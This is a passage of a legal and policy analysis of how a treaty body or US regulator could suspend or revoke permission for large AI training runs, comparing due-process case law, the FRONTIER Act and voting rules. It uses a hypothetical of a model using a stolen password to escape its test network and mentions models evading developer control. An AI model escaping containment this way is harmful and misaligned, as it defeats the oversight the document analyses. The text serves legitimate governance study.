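Hearings range from an exchange of letters to something like a trial. American courts choose between them with a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a Supreme Court decision that the Social Security Administration publishes. Eldridge received disability benefits until officials concluded that he was no longer disabled. They had told him their tentative view and let him reply in writing. He could have a full hearing after the payments stopped, but a decision would take more than a year, and he argued that the hearing should come first. The Court weighed three factors:

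- the private interest that the government's action affects;
- the risk of a mistaken loss under the existing procedure, and the probable value of extra safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the burden of those safeguards.

Eldridge lost. He would have received back payments if he had won at a later hearing, and his benefits did not depend on financial need. The decision to end his benefits also rested largely on medical reports, which officials can assess on paper. The Court contrasted his case with *Goldberg v. Kelly*, where it had required something close to a trial for welfare recipients because a mistaken cut-off could leave them with nothing to live on.

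The holder of the hypothetical run has a large private interest, since it could lose everything it has spent and pays for every idle day in the meantime. The loss won't leave anyone destitute, but it is harder to reverse than Eldridge's. Back payments would have made up most of what he lost, but a holder that wins a year later gets back an old checkpoint and a model that competitors may have overtaken. It should therefore get a fuller hearing before revocation than he did, unless the treaty provides generous compensation.

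The risk of error depends on what the parties dispute. If the holder accepts that the data left the network and disputes only what the containment condition meant, written submissions are enough. If the parties dispute whether the manager knew about the link, the decision-makers should question the manager and the contractor in person, because they have to judge who is telling the truth.

When a test score is disputed, repeating the test on new tasks may be more useful than arguing about the score. The Court in *Mathews* similarly observed that an evidentiary hearing is not always the most effective way to reach a decision.

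The government's interest in *Mathews* was mostly in avoiding the cost of hearings and of benefits paid to ineligible people while they waited. In the invented run, the main risk to the public from a longer hearing is the danger from training that continues in the meantime. If the treaty body holds the run at a checkpoint, that removes most of the danger and much of the reason to hurry, but the holder then bears the cost of every extra day.

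*Mathews* also concerned a programme that paid about 3.7 million people, so the Court judged the procedure by its results in ordinary cases and accepted that it might work badly in a few unusual ones. A treaty body might supervise only a dozen exempt runs, so it could decide case by case whether it needs to hear witnesses.

### Why China Telecom got no live hearing

China Telecom asked for a live hearing before a neutral adjudicator and for discovery, the right to obtain evidence from the government. The FCC instead allowed two rounds of written submissions and a period for public comment. The company filed a 72-page brief with 15 exhibits in the first round and another 62 pages in the second. The D.C. Circuit applied the *Mathews* test and held that these procedures were enough.

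The company's position was weak because it did not dispute the most important facts. It accepted that the Chinese government ultimately owned it and that the company had the technical ability to monitor and disrupt American communications. It accepted that it had not told the authorities about two applications to the FCC, although it denied that its conditions required this for minor applications. Foreign offices, including some in China, could access its American records through a shared database. The remaining arguments were about law and policy, and the judges saw no reason lawyers could not make them in writing.

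A year later, the D.C. Circuit rejected similar complaints from two other Chinese-owned carriers in *Pacific Networks Corp. v. FCC* (2023). Both cases involved national security, where American judges defer heavily to the government, so they probably show the least procedure that an American court would accept. The holder in the example has a better claim to a live hearing because it disputes what the manager knew.

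### Who has to prove what

If the evidence about the manager is evenly balanced after the hearing, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. The FCC put much of this burden on the carriers. It ordered China Telecom to show why revocation proceedings should not begin, and later found that the company had failed to rebut the government's concerns, according to the Benton Institute's *FCC Revokes China Telecom America's Telecommunications Services Authority*. In *China Unicom (Americas) Ops. v. FCC* (2024), the Ninth Circuit voted 2–1 to uphold another revocation, which the FCC had ordered after finding that the carrier had failed to dispel national security concerns.

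Mark and Scher recommend the opposite for AI approvals if free speech law protects the models or their output. The government would then have to justify a refusal, apply clear standards and decide promptly.

It makes sense to divide the burden of proof for an exemption. The treaty body should prove the misconduct it alleges, in this case that data left the network and that the manager knew. The holder should prove that its repair works, since its engineers made the repair and can demonstrate it. Putting the whole burden on the holder would be unfair because nobody can prove that a model will never cause harm. If the treaty body wants the holder to dispel a concern, it should specify what evidence would do so.

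To prove an ordinary breach, the treaty body should have to show that it more likely happened than not. An accusation of deliberate deception should have to meet a higher standard of proof, such as clear and convincing evidence, because it can lead to annulment and damage the holder's reputation for years.

Revocation for danger is different because a small probability of harm can be enough to justify it. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the FCC did not have to wait for a security risk to materialise before revoking an authorisation. Similarly, a 20 percent chance that a model could defeat its containment might justify ending a run. But the treaty body should have to show that the facts behind its estimate are probably true, for example that the testers used the right checkpoint and that the model had no prior access to the test answers.

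The court reviewed the FCC's findings for "substantial evidence", meaning it asked whether the record reasonably supported them. That standard is for judges reviewing a decision that has already been made. If the treaty body used it to decide whether to revoke an exemption, it could revoke on plausible evidence even when the evidence against revocation was stronger.

### The decision and its reasons

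Inspectors who have accused a manager of lying will find it hard to change their minds, so they should present their evidence and let other people decide. Justia's *Procedural Due Process* notes that when the Constitution requires a hearing, the tribunal must meet current standards of impartiality. Even in the disability programme in *Mathews*, different officials usually reconsidered disputed cases. A later section considers who should decide under a treaty.

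The decision should state the findings of fact and the evidence for them, answer the holder's main arguments, and explain why a milder measure would not be enough. In its China Telecom proceedings, the FCC asked whether anything short of revocation would address its concerns, and later explained why it thought nothing would. Written reasons stop officials from inventing a better justification once the holder appeals. They are of little use if officials paste the same paragraph into every decision, so an appeal should succeed if officials ignored an argument that could have changed the result.

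Reasons also make unequal treatment easier to detect. In a case Mark and Scher discuss, an Illinois village would connect a woman's property to the water supply only if she granted it a 33-foot easement, although it had asked her neighbours for 15 feet. The Supreme Court held that she could bring an equal protection claim if the village had singled her out without a rational basis. Mark and Scher think such a claim is very unlikely to succeed against the termination of an AI licence, but they advise regulators to document each developer's non-compliance in case a developer brings one.

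This advice suits training exemptions because there would be few holders, many from rival countries, and each would watch how the treaty body treated the others. If the body revokes a Chinese developer's exemption over an open maintenance link after letting an American developer off with a warning, it should explain in its written decisions how the two cases differ.

### Whether training continues in the meantime

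The FCC took about 19 months to revoke China Telecom's authority, counting from the government's recommendation in April 2020, and then gave the company 60 days to stop its services. The invented run could have finished five times before the FCC decided. Even a notice period of 30 days is long for this run. If training continues throughout, the chips perform:

40,000 × 4×10^14 × 2.592×10^6 seconds ≈ 4.1×10^25 FLOP

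That is 30 percent of the planned total and about 41 times the ceiling for an entire run under MIRI's draft. If the notice arrives on day 70 or later, the holder can finish the model before the treaty body decides whether to revoke the exemption.

The treaty body could let the run continue, slow it down, or hold it at a checkpoint. The table compares these options for 30-day and 10-day procedures. Slowed training uses a quarter of the chips and leaves the rest idle.

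| Until the decision | 30 days | 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 4.1×10^25 FLOP, no idle chips | 1.4×10^25 FLOP, no idle chips |
| Quarter speed | 1.0×10^25 FLOP, $54 million in idle chips | 3.5×10^24 FLOP, $18 million in idle chips |
| Held at a checkpoint | No training, $72 million in idle chips | No training, $24 million in idle chips |

It is reasonable to let the holder keep training at full speed while the case is pending if the alleged breach, such as a series of late reports, doesn't make further training more dangerous. The treaty body can make the holder train at its own risk by requiring it to delete every checkpoint saved after the notice if it loses. Deletion is a poor safeguard if the alleged breach is a data leak, because someone outside may already have a copy.

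Slowing the run is usually a bad compromise. It costs the holder three-quarters as much as a full stop, and over 30 days the model still receives ten times the compute that MIRI's draft would allow for an entire run. Limits aimed at the particular danger are cheaper and work better. In the example, inspectors could cut every outside connection, take control of the network equipment and let training continue at full speed. Isolation would not stop the model from getting better at hacking, so if that were the concern, inspectors could let pre-training continue but forbid the holder to start reinforcement learning on hacking tasks.

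Holding the run at a checkpoint is a suspension, whatever the treaty calls it, and it needs its own justification. Suppose the chance that the allegation is true is *p*, that 30 more days of training would do harm worth *D* if it is true, and that the idle chips are wasted only if it is false. A hold is worthwhile when:

*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × $72 million

The harm must exceed $72 million if the allegation has a 50 percent chance of being true, and $648 million if the chance is 10 percent. A month of late reports would rarely cause harm on that scale, but a model that can break out of its containment could. Nobody can estimate this harm, *D*, precisely, but the treaty body should at least have to explain why it thinks *D* would be large enough.

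A shorter procedure reduces the drawbacks of every option. The treaty body could send the notice and evidence on day 40, receive a written reply on day 44, hear witnesses on day 46 and decide by day 50. This schedule is demanding, but the holder already has its own logs and can keep lawyers on call. A dispute over an evaluation may take longer, because the testers have to repeat the test and the holder may want to propose new safeguards.

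A holder that is still training has a reason to ask for extensions, while a treaty body that has stopped the run can take its time as the holder waits. An extension should therefore disadvantage the side that asks for it. If the holder asks for another week, training should stop for that week. If the treaty body asks for it, a run held at a checkpoint should resume under inspectors' control, unless the treaty body can show that even isolated training would be dangerous.

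## Emergency suspension without a prior hearing

Sometimes even a ten-day procedure is too slow. Suppose that at 2 a.m. on day 40 of the invented run, an inspector sees the model using a stolen password to log in to a computer outside its test network. The model could do serious damage before anyone has drafted a notice. The treaty body must be able to issue a provisional order (a short emergency order based on a preliminary judgement) and hear the holder afterwards.

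The suspension order costs the holder $2.4 million a day, even if the inspector has misread the log. The rules on emergency suspensions therefore have to cover what happens after a suspension as well as when one is allowed.

### When the hearing can wait

The U.S. Supreme Court allowed a city to act before holding a hearing in *North American Cold Storage Co. v. City of Chicago* (1908). Health inspectors told a warehouse to hand over 47 barrels of poultry that they believed had gone bad. When the company refused, the city blocked its deliveries. The Court held that the city could seize and destroy rotten food without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards and recover damages if the food had been fit to eat. The company argued that poultry in cold storage could wait for a hearing, but the Court questioned what would prevent its removal in the meantime.

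Keeping a checkpoint during a long dispute is risky, since someone could steal it or resume training from it. But an encrypted file is much easier to secure than the 47 barrels of poultry at issue in North American Cold Storage Co. v. City of Chicago (1908). An emergency order should therefore stop the training without deleting anything.

In later cases, the Court paid more attention to the hearing held after the suspension. *Mackey v. Montrym* (1979) concerned a Massachusetts law that suspended a driver's licence for 90 days if the driver refused a breath test after an arrest for drunk driving. The Court applied the *Mathews* test and upheld the law 5–4. A police officer had to swear to the facts, which made a mistake unlikely, and the driver could get a hearing as soon as he handed in his licence.

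On the same day, the Court decided *Barry v. Barchi*. New York had suspended a harness racing trainer for 15 days after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. The Court agreed that the state could suspend him before a hearing based on the test. But it held the procedure unconstitutional because the law set no deadline for the hearing and gave officials up to 30 days after it to decide, so a trainer could serve his whole suspension before anyone ruled on it.

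In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court allowed a longer wait. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had suspended a bank president after a grand jury indicted him. The law gave him a hearing within 30 days of his request and a decision within 60 days after that. The Court unanimously upheld the law, partly because the indictment showed that the suspension was not baseless.

In the three later cases, officials' suspicion was backed by an officer's sworn report, a laboratory test or an indictment. For a training run, the equivalent could be a network log that a second inspector has checked, or a test result that indicated danger and was confirmed on new tasks. A rumour that the holder is careless would not be enough.

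The danger also has to be too urgent for a hearing. If the treaty body can hear and decide a case in ten days, it should halt a run before the hearing only if serious harm could plausibly occur within those ten days. The stolen password clearly meets this test, but a forecast that the model will become dangerous around day 80 doesn't, because the treaty body can hold the hearing by day 50. If ordinary hearings were slow, many more cases would meet the test, which is another reason to make hearings fast.

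### The seven-day check in aviation

American aviation law adds a useful step between the halt and the full hearing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can suspend or revoke the certificates of pilots, mechanics and airlines. An appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, normally puts the order on hold until the Board decides. The FAA can avoid this delay by declaring that an emergency exists and that safety requires the order to take effect immediately.

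The certificate holder then has 48 hours to ask the Board to review that declaration, and the Board must rule within five days of the request. If it finds no emergency, the holder can keep flying during the appeal. If it agrees with the FAA, the order stays in force, and the Board must decide the whole appeal within 60 days of the FAA's declaration.

This procedure separates the question of whether the FAA was right to act immediately from whether it was right to act at all. The first question is narrower and suits a quick ruling. In the training example, a reviewer could establish within days that the login happened and the connection was still open, and leave the cause for the full hearing.

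The first ruling comes at most seven days after the order. Seven idle days would cost the holder of the hypothetical run $16.8 million. The 60-day limit suits training less well, because 60 idle days would cost $144 million.

### What section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would cover

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The power would therefore cover training as well as release.

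The bill would create neither a moratorium nor exemptions, so the Secretary would be stopping something that developers may lawfully do, whereas a treaty body would be suspending a special permission. A treaty could make brief halts somewhat easier to order, because a holder that accepted close supervision in return for its permission has less reason to complain about them. But idle chips cost the same in either case, and the developer needs an answer just as quickly.

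The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also happen in one of several ways, such as the model helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

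An imminent catastrophic risk is then "a present or impending catastrophic risk". This wording is loose because it requires the risk to be present or close but sets no limit on when the harm might occur. A model that might help someone build a weapon in three years arguably creates a foreseeable risk today. A court would probably try to give "imminent" some meaning, but a treaty should avoid the problem by requiring that the harm could occur before an ordinary hearing would end.

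The definition of a frontier model creates another difficulty during training, because it covers a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. The invented run passes that threshold on day 73, when the holder has spent about $174 million. On day 40, the holder could argue that it has no frontier model yet. The Secretary could reply that the bill's definition of a frontier developer includes one that has "initiated the training of" such a model, so a planned total above the threshold should be enough. The Secretary's reading makes more sense for an emergency power, but the bill should state it expressly.

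### From the first warning to a final order

If a licensed auditor finds that a model from one of the largest developers poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the auditor must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary may also act without a referral.

The Secretary can issue a provisional order after only a preliminary determination that the risk exists, and needs no technical assessment at this stage. The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security, but the Under Secretary could not block the order.

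The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to correct the problem and be heard before issuing the order. The bill sets no minimum period, so a few hours might be enough. The Secretary can skip these steps if the risk is too imminent to allow them, but must serve written reasons for doing so with the order. The developer must then promptly get its chance to correct the problem. This exception is narrower than the one in American licensing law for "public health, interest, or safety", because it applies only when there is too little time for the normal steps and requires reasons in the particular case.

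The order takes effect when the developer receives it. It must describe the dangerous activity, the restrictions, the preliminary basis for them, and the criteria for lifting them. If the developer could remove the danger, the order must also explain how. In the case of the stolen password, it might require the developer to close the connection, replace the exposed passwords, and let inspectors try to break out of the test network.

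Instead of halting the whole run, the Secretary could restrict part of the development or allow it only under specified safeguards, such as training only on machines with no outside connection. The order would also bind affiliates and successors, so a developer couldn't escape it by moving the weights to a subsidiary and continuing there. It would normally cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs.

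The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of receiving the request. The Secretary must disclose all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The table shows the longest possible timetable for the hypothetical run, assuming the chips sit idle throughout.

| Days after the order | What happens | Cost of idle chips |
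|---|---|---|
| 10 | Last day to request a hearing | $24 million |
| 40 | Last day for a decision, if the request came on day 10 | $96 million |
| 45 | Provisional order lapses | $108 million |
| 135 | Final order issued on day 45 lapses | $324 million |
| 225 | First 90-day renewal lapses | $540 million |

A developer can shorten this timetable by immediately asking for a hearing. The provisional order lapses seven days after the decision if that comes before day 45. A request on the first day would produce a decision by day 31 and end the provisional order by day 38. The seven days give the Secretary time to prepare a final order after winning, but a developer that wins should be able to restart at once because another week costs $16.8 million. The bill would probably allow an immediate restart, because the Secretary must rescind an order once the activity would no longer present an imminent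 catastrophic risk.

A final order needs a full written finding that gives the facts and main reasons. The Secretary can issue one only while the provisional order is still in force, and only after deciding any request for a hearing. If the Secretary hasn't made that decision by the end of day 45, the provisional order lapses and the developer can resume. The Secretary can't issue another provisional order against the same activity unless the facts are materially different. Under MIRI's draft, by contrast, the chips stay idle until the treaty body acts.

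Developers would have good reason to obey an emergency order. Breaking one could cost up to $10 million a day, about four times the cost of leaving the hypothetical run's chips idle, and a person who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years.

### Where the bill stands

The FRONTIER Act is still a bill. It has six sponsors, three from each party, and the House sent it to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September the bill's main Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill might reach the floor in December.

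The midterm elections changed those plans. Democrats won both chambers, and Obernolte's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is reworking the bill and may proceed without him, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 19 November she released an outline, but not the full text, of a version that would let stronger state laws survive (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Neither account mentions a change to the emergency powers.

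The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Any bill that has not passed by then must start over. Democrats will also take over the Energy and Commerce Committee, the lead committee for the bill (Keith, 2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*). Section 8 is therefore best read as a detailed proposal that may never become law in this form.

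Some supporters of the bill think its emergency power comes too late. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to make companies close gaps in their safeguards before a catastrophe was imminent. A treaty body would already have milder tools, because it could enforce an exemption's conditions. If it did so promptly, it would need fewer emergency orders.

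### A shutdown bill, a model law and the June restriction

According to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, a second bill would similarly let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems deemed capable of causing "catastrophic harm". Members of both parties proposed it in July 2026, citing the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

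A test based on capability could cover many more models than one based on imminence. It could cover a model that might be able to write a devastating computer virus, even if the model is in a sealed laboratory where nobody can ask it to write one. A capability test makes sense for deciding which models need strong containment. For an emergency halt, the treaty body should also ask whether the containment is failing or likely to fail soon.

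The two bills could also conflict. Any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only under section 8 or another law that expressly referred to it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office describes this rule as covering "any federal actor". If Congress passed both bills unchanged, developers could argue that section 8 barred a Homeland Security shutdown. An American law implementing a moratorium would also need to refer expressly to section 8, or officials might be unable to enforce the treaty body's emergency halts.

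The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, a 2024 model bill from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, instead combined emergency powers with permits for the most dangerous AI systems. That is closer to a training exemption, because officials would already know about the run and its safeguards when an emergency began. They could use the network plans in the application to check a claim that the model had escaped its test network. The Secretary of Commerce, by contrast, might have to start by finding out what the developer was training.

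In June 2026, the American government used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, without needing any of these bills. This is a precedent for sudden government action against a frontier model, but a weak one for halting a training run, because the controls restricted access to finished models.

Section 8 might not have prevented it either, because the exclusive rule applies only if an imminent catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the government's reason. Export controls serve national security and foreign policy more broadly, so the department could have cited those grounds instead. Trahan has called existing federal AI governance "ad hoc, opaque and blunt" (Whitford, 2026, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*), but her bill would replace only part of it. A treaty has the same weakness if member states can halt an exempt run under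 their own trade or security laws, so it should require them to report and justify any such halt to the treaty body.

### How much danger justifies the cost

If the invented run stops for the full 45 days of a provisional order, the idle chips cost $108 million. Suppose the feared incident would cause $10 billion in harm. The halt is worth its cost if it reduces the probability of that incident by more than:

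$108 million / $10 billion ≈ 1.1%

The halt would therefore have to reduce the risk by at least 1.1 percentage points. If the chance of the incident is 4 percent and the halt would prevent a quarter of such incidents, it would reduce the risk by 1 percentage point, just short of that threshold. Unlike the formula in the previous section, this calculation counts the idle chips as a loss even when the danger is real.

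| Length of halt | Cost | Reduction needed for $10 billion of harm | Reduction needed for $1 billion of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | $16.8 million | 0.17 points | 1.7 points |
| 45 days | $108 million | 1.1 points | 11 points |
| 135 days | $324 million | 3.2 points | 32 points |

A four-month halt needs much stronger evidence than a one-week halt, which can be worthwhile even when the evidence is quite weak. Inspectors learn a lot in the first week, when they can examine the network logs and test the checkpoint. A treaty should therefore require stronger evidence as a halt gets longer. The FRONTIER Act partly does this, since a final order needs a full finding and a provisional one doesn't. But at the hearing, the Secretary only has to show "adequate evidence", which the bill doesn't define, and the developer gets no further hearing before a 90-day final order. Before issuing that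 order, the Secretary should have to prove that the key facts are more likely true than not.

The calculation's $108 million covers only the idle chips, not other losses from a long pause, such as the delay to a medical model that might save lives. The $10 billion leaves out deaths, unless someone puts a price on them. The halt may only delay the incident, at a cost of $108 million, if the holder restarts the same model behind the same weak barrier on day 46. It may also do little about a checkpoint that someone has already stolen.

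The calculation can also justify almost any suspension if the imagined harm is large enough. Against a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, a 45-day halt is justified if it reduces the risk by only about 0.01 percentage points. Nobody can estimate the danger of a new model that precisely, so an anxious official could always claim that the risk was high enough. This is a good reason to require evidence of a specific fault or capability before doing the calculation.

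Even well-judged halts will often look like mistakes. At the 1.1 percent threshold, the treaty body would stop about 93 runs to prevent one $10 billion incident, at a total cost of about $10 billion. The other 92 holders would feel unfairly treated. A treaty could ease this by compensating holders whose runs turned out to be safe. If one run in ten suffered a mistaken seven-day halt, the idle chips would cost an average of $1.7 million per run. A fee of 0.7 percent on the $240 million cost of each run would cover that. A holder whose own carelessness caused the alarm should get nothing.

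### A pretext for stopping a rival

A government could use an emergency order against a company it disliked, or to help a competitor. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act makes this fairly easy for the first 45 days. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on thin evidence and let it lapse without issuing a final one. Ordinary court review begins only after a final order, so no court would review the evidence. The company would have lost $108 million, and section 8 provides no compensation.

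The bill has some safeguards against this. The Secretary must send the order and its preliminary basis to congressional committees within three days, and must defend the evidence if the company asks for a hearing. But the Secretary can choose the hearing officer. The public may not be told about the order, since the bill requires publication only of final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order. The company could bring a constitutional claim against section 8 or the Secretary's authority, which is different from disputing the Secretary's facts.

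A quick check like aviation's would help. If someone outside the body that ordered the halt had to confirm the emergency within seven days, a baseless order would cost the holder $16.8 million instead of $108 million. An official with a weak case would also be less likely to order a halt. Independent reviewers may defer too readily to officials who warn of catastrophe, so they should see the logs and test results as well as the officials' summary.

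### One renewal after another

The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary renew a final order any number of times, for up to 90 days each time. Each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts, so the Secretary can't keep relying on a connection that the developer closed months ago. But the bill gives the developer no new hearing. The developer can apply to have the order lifted, with an answer due within 14 days, or go to court.

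For a 100-day run, even the first final order may have much the same effect as revocation. With two renewals, the halt could last 315 days and cost $756 million, more than three times the planned cost of the run. By then the chips would probably have moved to other work. The holder would still have the exemption in name, and officials would not have had to prove grounds for revoking it.

Sometimes the danger will last because nobody knows how to fix it, and lifting the order just to avoid a long suspension would then be reckless. A reasonable rule would allow a provisional order of up to 14 days and then, after a hearing, the same 30-day suspension as for a worrying test result. Any extension should depend on a repair plan with dates that inspectors consider realistic. Without such a plan, the treaty body would have to start revocation proceedings or let the run resume.

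### Waiting for a court

Under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, a developer normally can't ask a court to lift a provisional order. After a final order, it can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within ten days and move as fast as possible, though the Act sets no deadline for judgment. The final order stays in force during the case unless the court decides otherwise, and the court can overturn it only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

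There are good reasons to keep courts out at first. A judge who knew little about AI might let a dangerous run resume after hearing a confident company lawyer and an exhausted official. If the model then broke into a power company's network, the regulator couldn't undo the damage by winning an appeal. Restricting review for a few days also gives inspectors time to organize the evidence.

A 45-day suspension is much harder to defend. A developer could argue from *Barry v. Barchi* that a decision on day 40 comes too late to provide much relief. The government would cite *FDIC v. Mallen*, where the Court accepted a wait of up to 90 days for a decision, and would point out that the developer could have asked for a hearing on the first day. The government might well win, especially if an independent auditor had referred the model. But the suspended bank president in *Mallen* had a job that could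 last for years, while 90 days would use up most of a training run.

A developer that skips the hearing to reach a court sooner would give up its only hearing on the evidence and might gain nothing. If it does not request a hearing, the Secretary can issue a final order as soon as the ten-day period ends, and the developer can then sue. But the Secretary could also wait until day 45.

A treaty could avoid that dilemma by letting the holder challenge the emergency within 48 hours of the halt and requiring an independent ruling five days later. The run would stay stopped until the ruling, when the reviewer could let training resume if the treaty body had produced no solid evidence of danger or if inspectors had already closed the gap that caused the alarm. In the 2 a.m. example, the holder would have an answer by day 47.

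## Who decides under a treaty and who can appeal

A treaty normally binds the states that join it, while a developer gets its permission to train and its right to go to court from national law. An order to stop a run therefore has to pass from the treaty body to a state and then to the developer. A fast hearing is of little use if the order is delayed or blocked before it reaches the developer, or if the developer has no right to be heard by whichever body actually makes the decision.

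### How an order reaches the developer

Suppose that on day 40 of the invented run, two hacking tests indicate that the model has become dangerous, and the treaty body orders a pause. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, has member states promise not to permit forbidden training in their territory and requires them to make developers comply. In many countries, a treaty doesn't bind private companies until the legislature passes a law. The draft requires every state to have an agency that can penalise banned AI research but doesn't require the same for training runs, so a state could receive the order and have no legal way to carry it out.

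National law can also cause delay. If the regulator has to satisfy itself that the model is dangerous, it may want to repeat the tests. The developer might persuade a national court to block the regulator's order in the meantime, and the state would then break the treaty even though its government wanted to comply.

The government may also refuse to pass on the order, in which case the draft lets another member state raise a dispute. The holder's state has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. If training continued for those five days, it would use about 6.9×10^24 FLOP, nearly seven times the draft's ceiling for an entire run. If the explanation doesn't resolve the dispute, the other state can ask the Executive Council to intervene. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand that the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions",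 which include sabotage and military force. Most governments would hesitate to take such steps over a disputed test score.

A simple improvement would be to make the national permit valid only while the treaty exemption is in force. If the treaty body suspended the exemption, the permit would then be suspended automatically, and the data centre could help enforce the suspension. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a proposal by Robert Trager and others to require companies to have a licence to train above a compute threshold and to let compute providers refuse to serve a company without one. If the developer is based in one state and trains in another, the suspension order should bind both states.

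An automatic suspension makes it more important that the developer can challenge the order at the treaty level. National courts often treat international organisations as immune from suit, and the national regulator can say that it made no decision. Without a treaty-level appeal, a developer that thinks the testers left the answers in the task files may have no body that will hear its objection.

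### Secretariat, director, council or regulator

If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty gives the treaty body the power to pause a run but doesn't say which organ would use it. The staff of the Technical Secretariat would know the evidence best, but they might be judging their own tests. The Director-General, who heads the staff, could act within minutes and overrule a nervous tester. But the Council appoints the Director-General for four years and decides whether to grant a second term, so a director who halts a powerful state's run in the third year may not be reappointed. A single, longer term would remove that pressure.

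The Council has more authority over governments, because its members are the states that have to enforce the decision. It is also slower and more political, and it needs ten of its 15 members present to make a decision. The conference of all member states only has to meet once a year, so a 100-day run could begin and end between meetings.

A national regulator knows the company and can send officials to its offices, but the regulator's government may badly want the run to finish. Scholefield and colleagues try to reduce this problem with a network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models. They propose a conditional treaty rather than a moratorium. The institutes would test models during development, and developers could train above a compute threshold as long as the institutes were convinced that the model didn't pose an unacceptable risk. If the institutes found such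 a risk, the member states would have to make sure that development paused.

One government can control a single regulator more easily than a network of institutes. But the recommendations don't cover what happens if the UK institute finds a risk unacceptable and the American one disagrees, and they give the developer no appeal. A hostile institute could also remain unconvinced indefinitely, and the UK institute has said that evaluations can't currently certify that a system is safe. A treaty could require any pause to have the agreement of two institutes from outside the developer's state.

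It also helps to separate proposing a decision from making it. At the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining of the ocean floor beyond national waters, many questions need two organs, one to start the process and another to take the final decision (Wolfrum 1995). For training exemptions, the director could suspend a run and propose revocation, and someone else could decide whether to revoke.

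### How voting rules change the result

The draft treaty in If Anyone Builds It requires a two-thirds vote of the Council, or ten of its 15 members, to exempt a large training run. The draft doesn't mention revocation, but the Council takes most decisions by simple majority, so eight votes could probably revoke an exemption. The holder might argue that revocation also requires two-thirds. If that argument succeeded, six members could block revocation even if the run was dangerous, and the holder's government would need only five allies.

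A simple model shows how much the rule matters. Suppose that each member has a 70 percent chance of correctly judging whether a run is dangerous, independently of the others, and that a single official is no more accurate.

| Who must agree to stop the run | Chance of stopping a safe run | Chance of leaving a dangerous run going |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 30% | 30% |
| 8 of 15 members | 5% | 5% |
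| 10 of 15 members | 0.4% | 28% |

Under a two-thirds rule, the Council would almost never stop a safe run, but it would fail to stop more than a quarter of the dangerous ones. The rule works much better for granting exemptions, because a dangerous run would get ten votes only 0.4 percent of the time. It therefore makes sense to require ten votes to grant an exemption and eight to revoke one. The holder has far more at stake by day 40 ($96 million) than before the grant, but compensating innocent holders addresses that better than a rule that lets dangerous runs continue.

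Governments don't judge independently, because they read the same inspection report and vote with their allies. The Council's size is therefore a weak safeguard if its members follow two or three governments. If the 15 members voted as three blocs of five, any two blocs would make ten votes, so both voting rules would give the same result and the Council would be wrong about 22 percent of the time. A director who had studied the logs and was right 90 percent of the time would do better alone.

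Scher and colleagues' version depends even more on the great powers. Its technical body can order a pause, but the United States and China can each veto that decision as members of the Executive Council. The veto is in effect an appeal that works best for American and Chinese companies. The United States could lift a pause on an American run by itself, but a French developer would have to persuade one of the two governments to veto a pause on its run.

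### Suspensions that lapse without confirmation

The Director-General's emergency changes to compute thresholds lapse after 30 days unless the Council approves them, but the website's draft sets no such limit on pause orders. Applying the same rule to pause orders would let one official act quickly while giving states a later check on the decision.

One weakness of this check is that Council members can end a suspension without voting against it. The quorum is ten, so if six of the 15 members stay away, the Council can't meet and the order lapses without anyone having to explain publicly why a dangerous run should continue. The 30-day order is also longer than necessary, since 14 days leaves time for a hearing.

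The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea contains a stricter version of this rule. Under *Part XI. Section 4*, the Seabed Authority's 36-member Council can issue emergency orders to prevent serious harm to the marine environment, including orders to suspend mining operations. An order needs the votes of three-quarters of the members present and voting, or 27 votes if everyone takes part. It binds for at most 30 days unless the Council confirms it by consensus, which means that no member formally objects.

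Ten members could therefore block an order at the start, and a single member could end it a month later. Even an honest attempt to reach consensus might outlast the order, which expires after 30 days. The Council's president has up to 14 days to establish whether anyone would object, then three days to set up a conciliation committee, which has another 14 days to report, for a total of 31 days.

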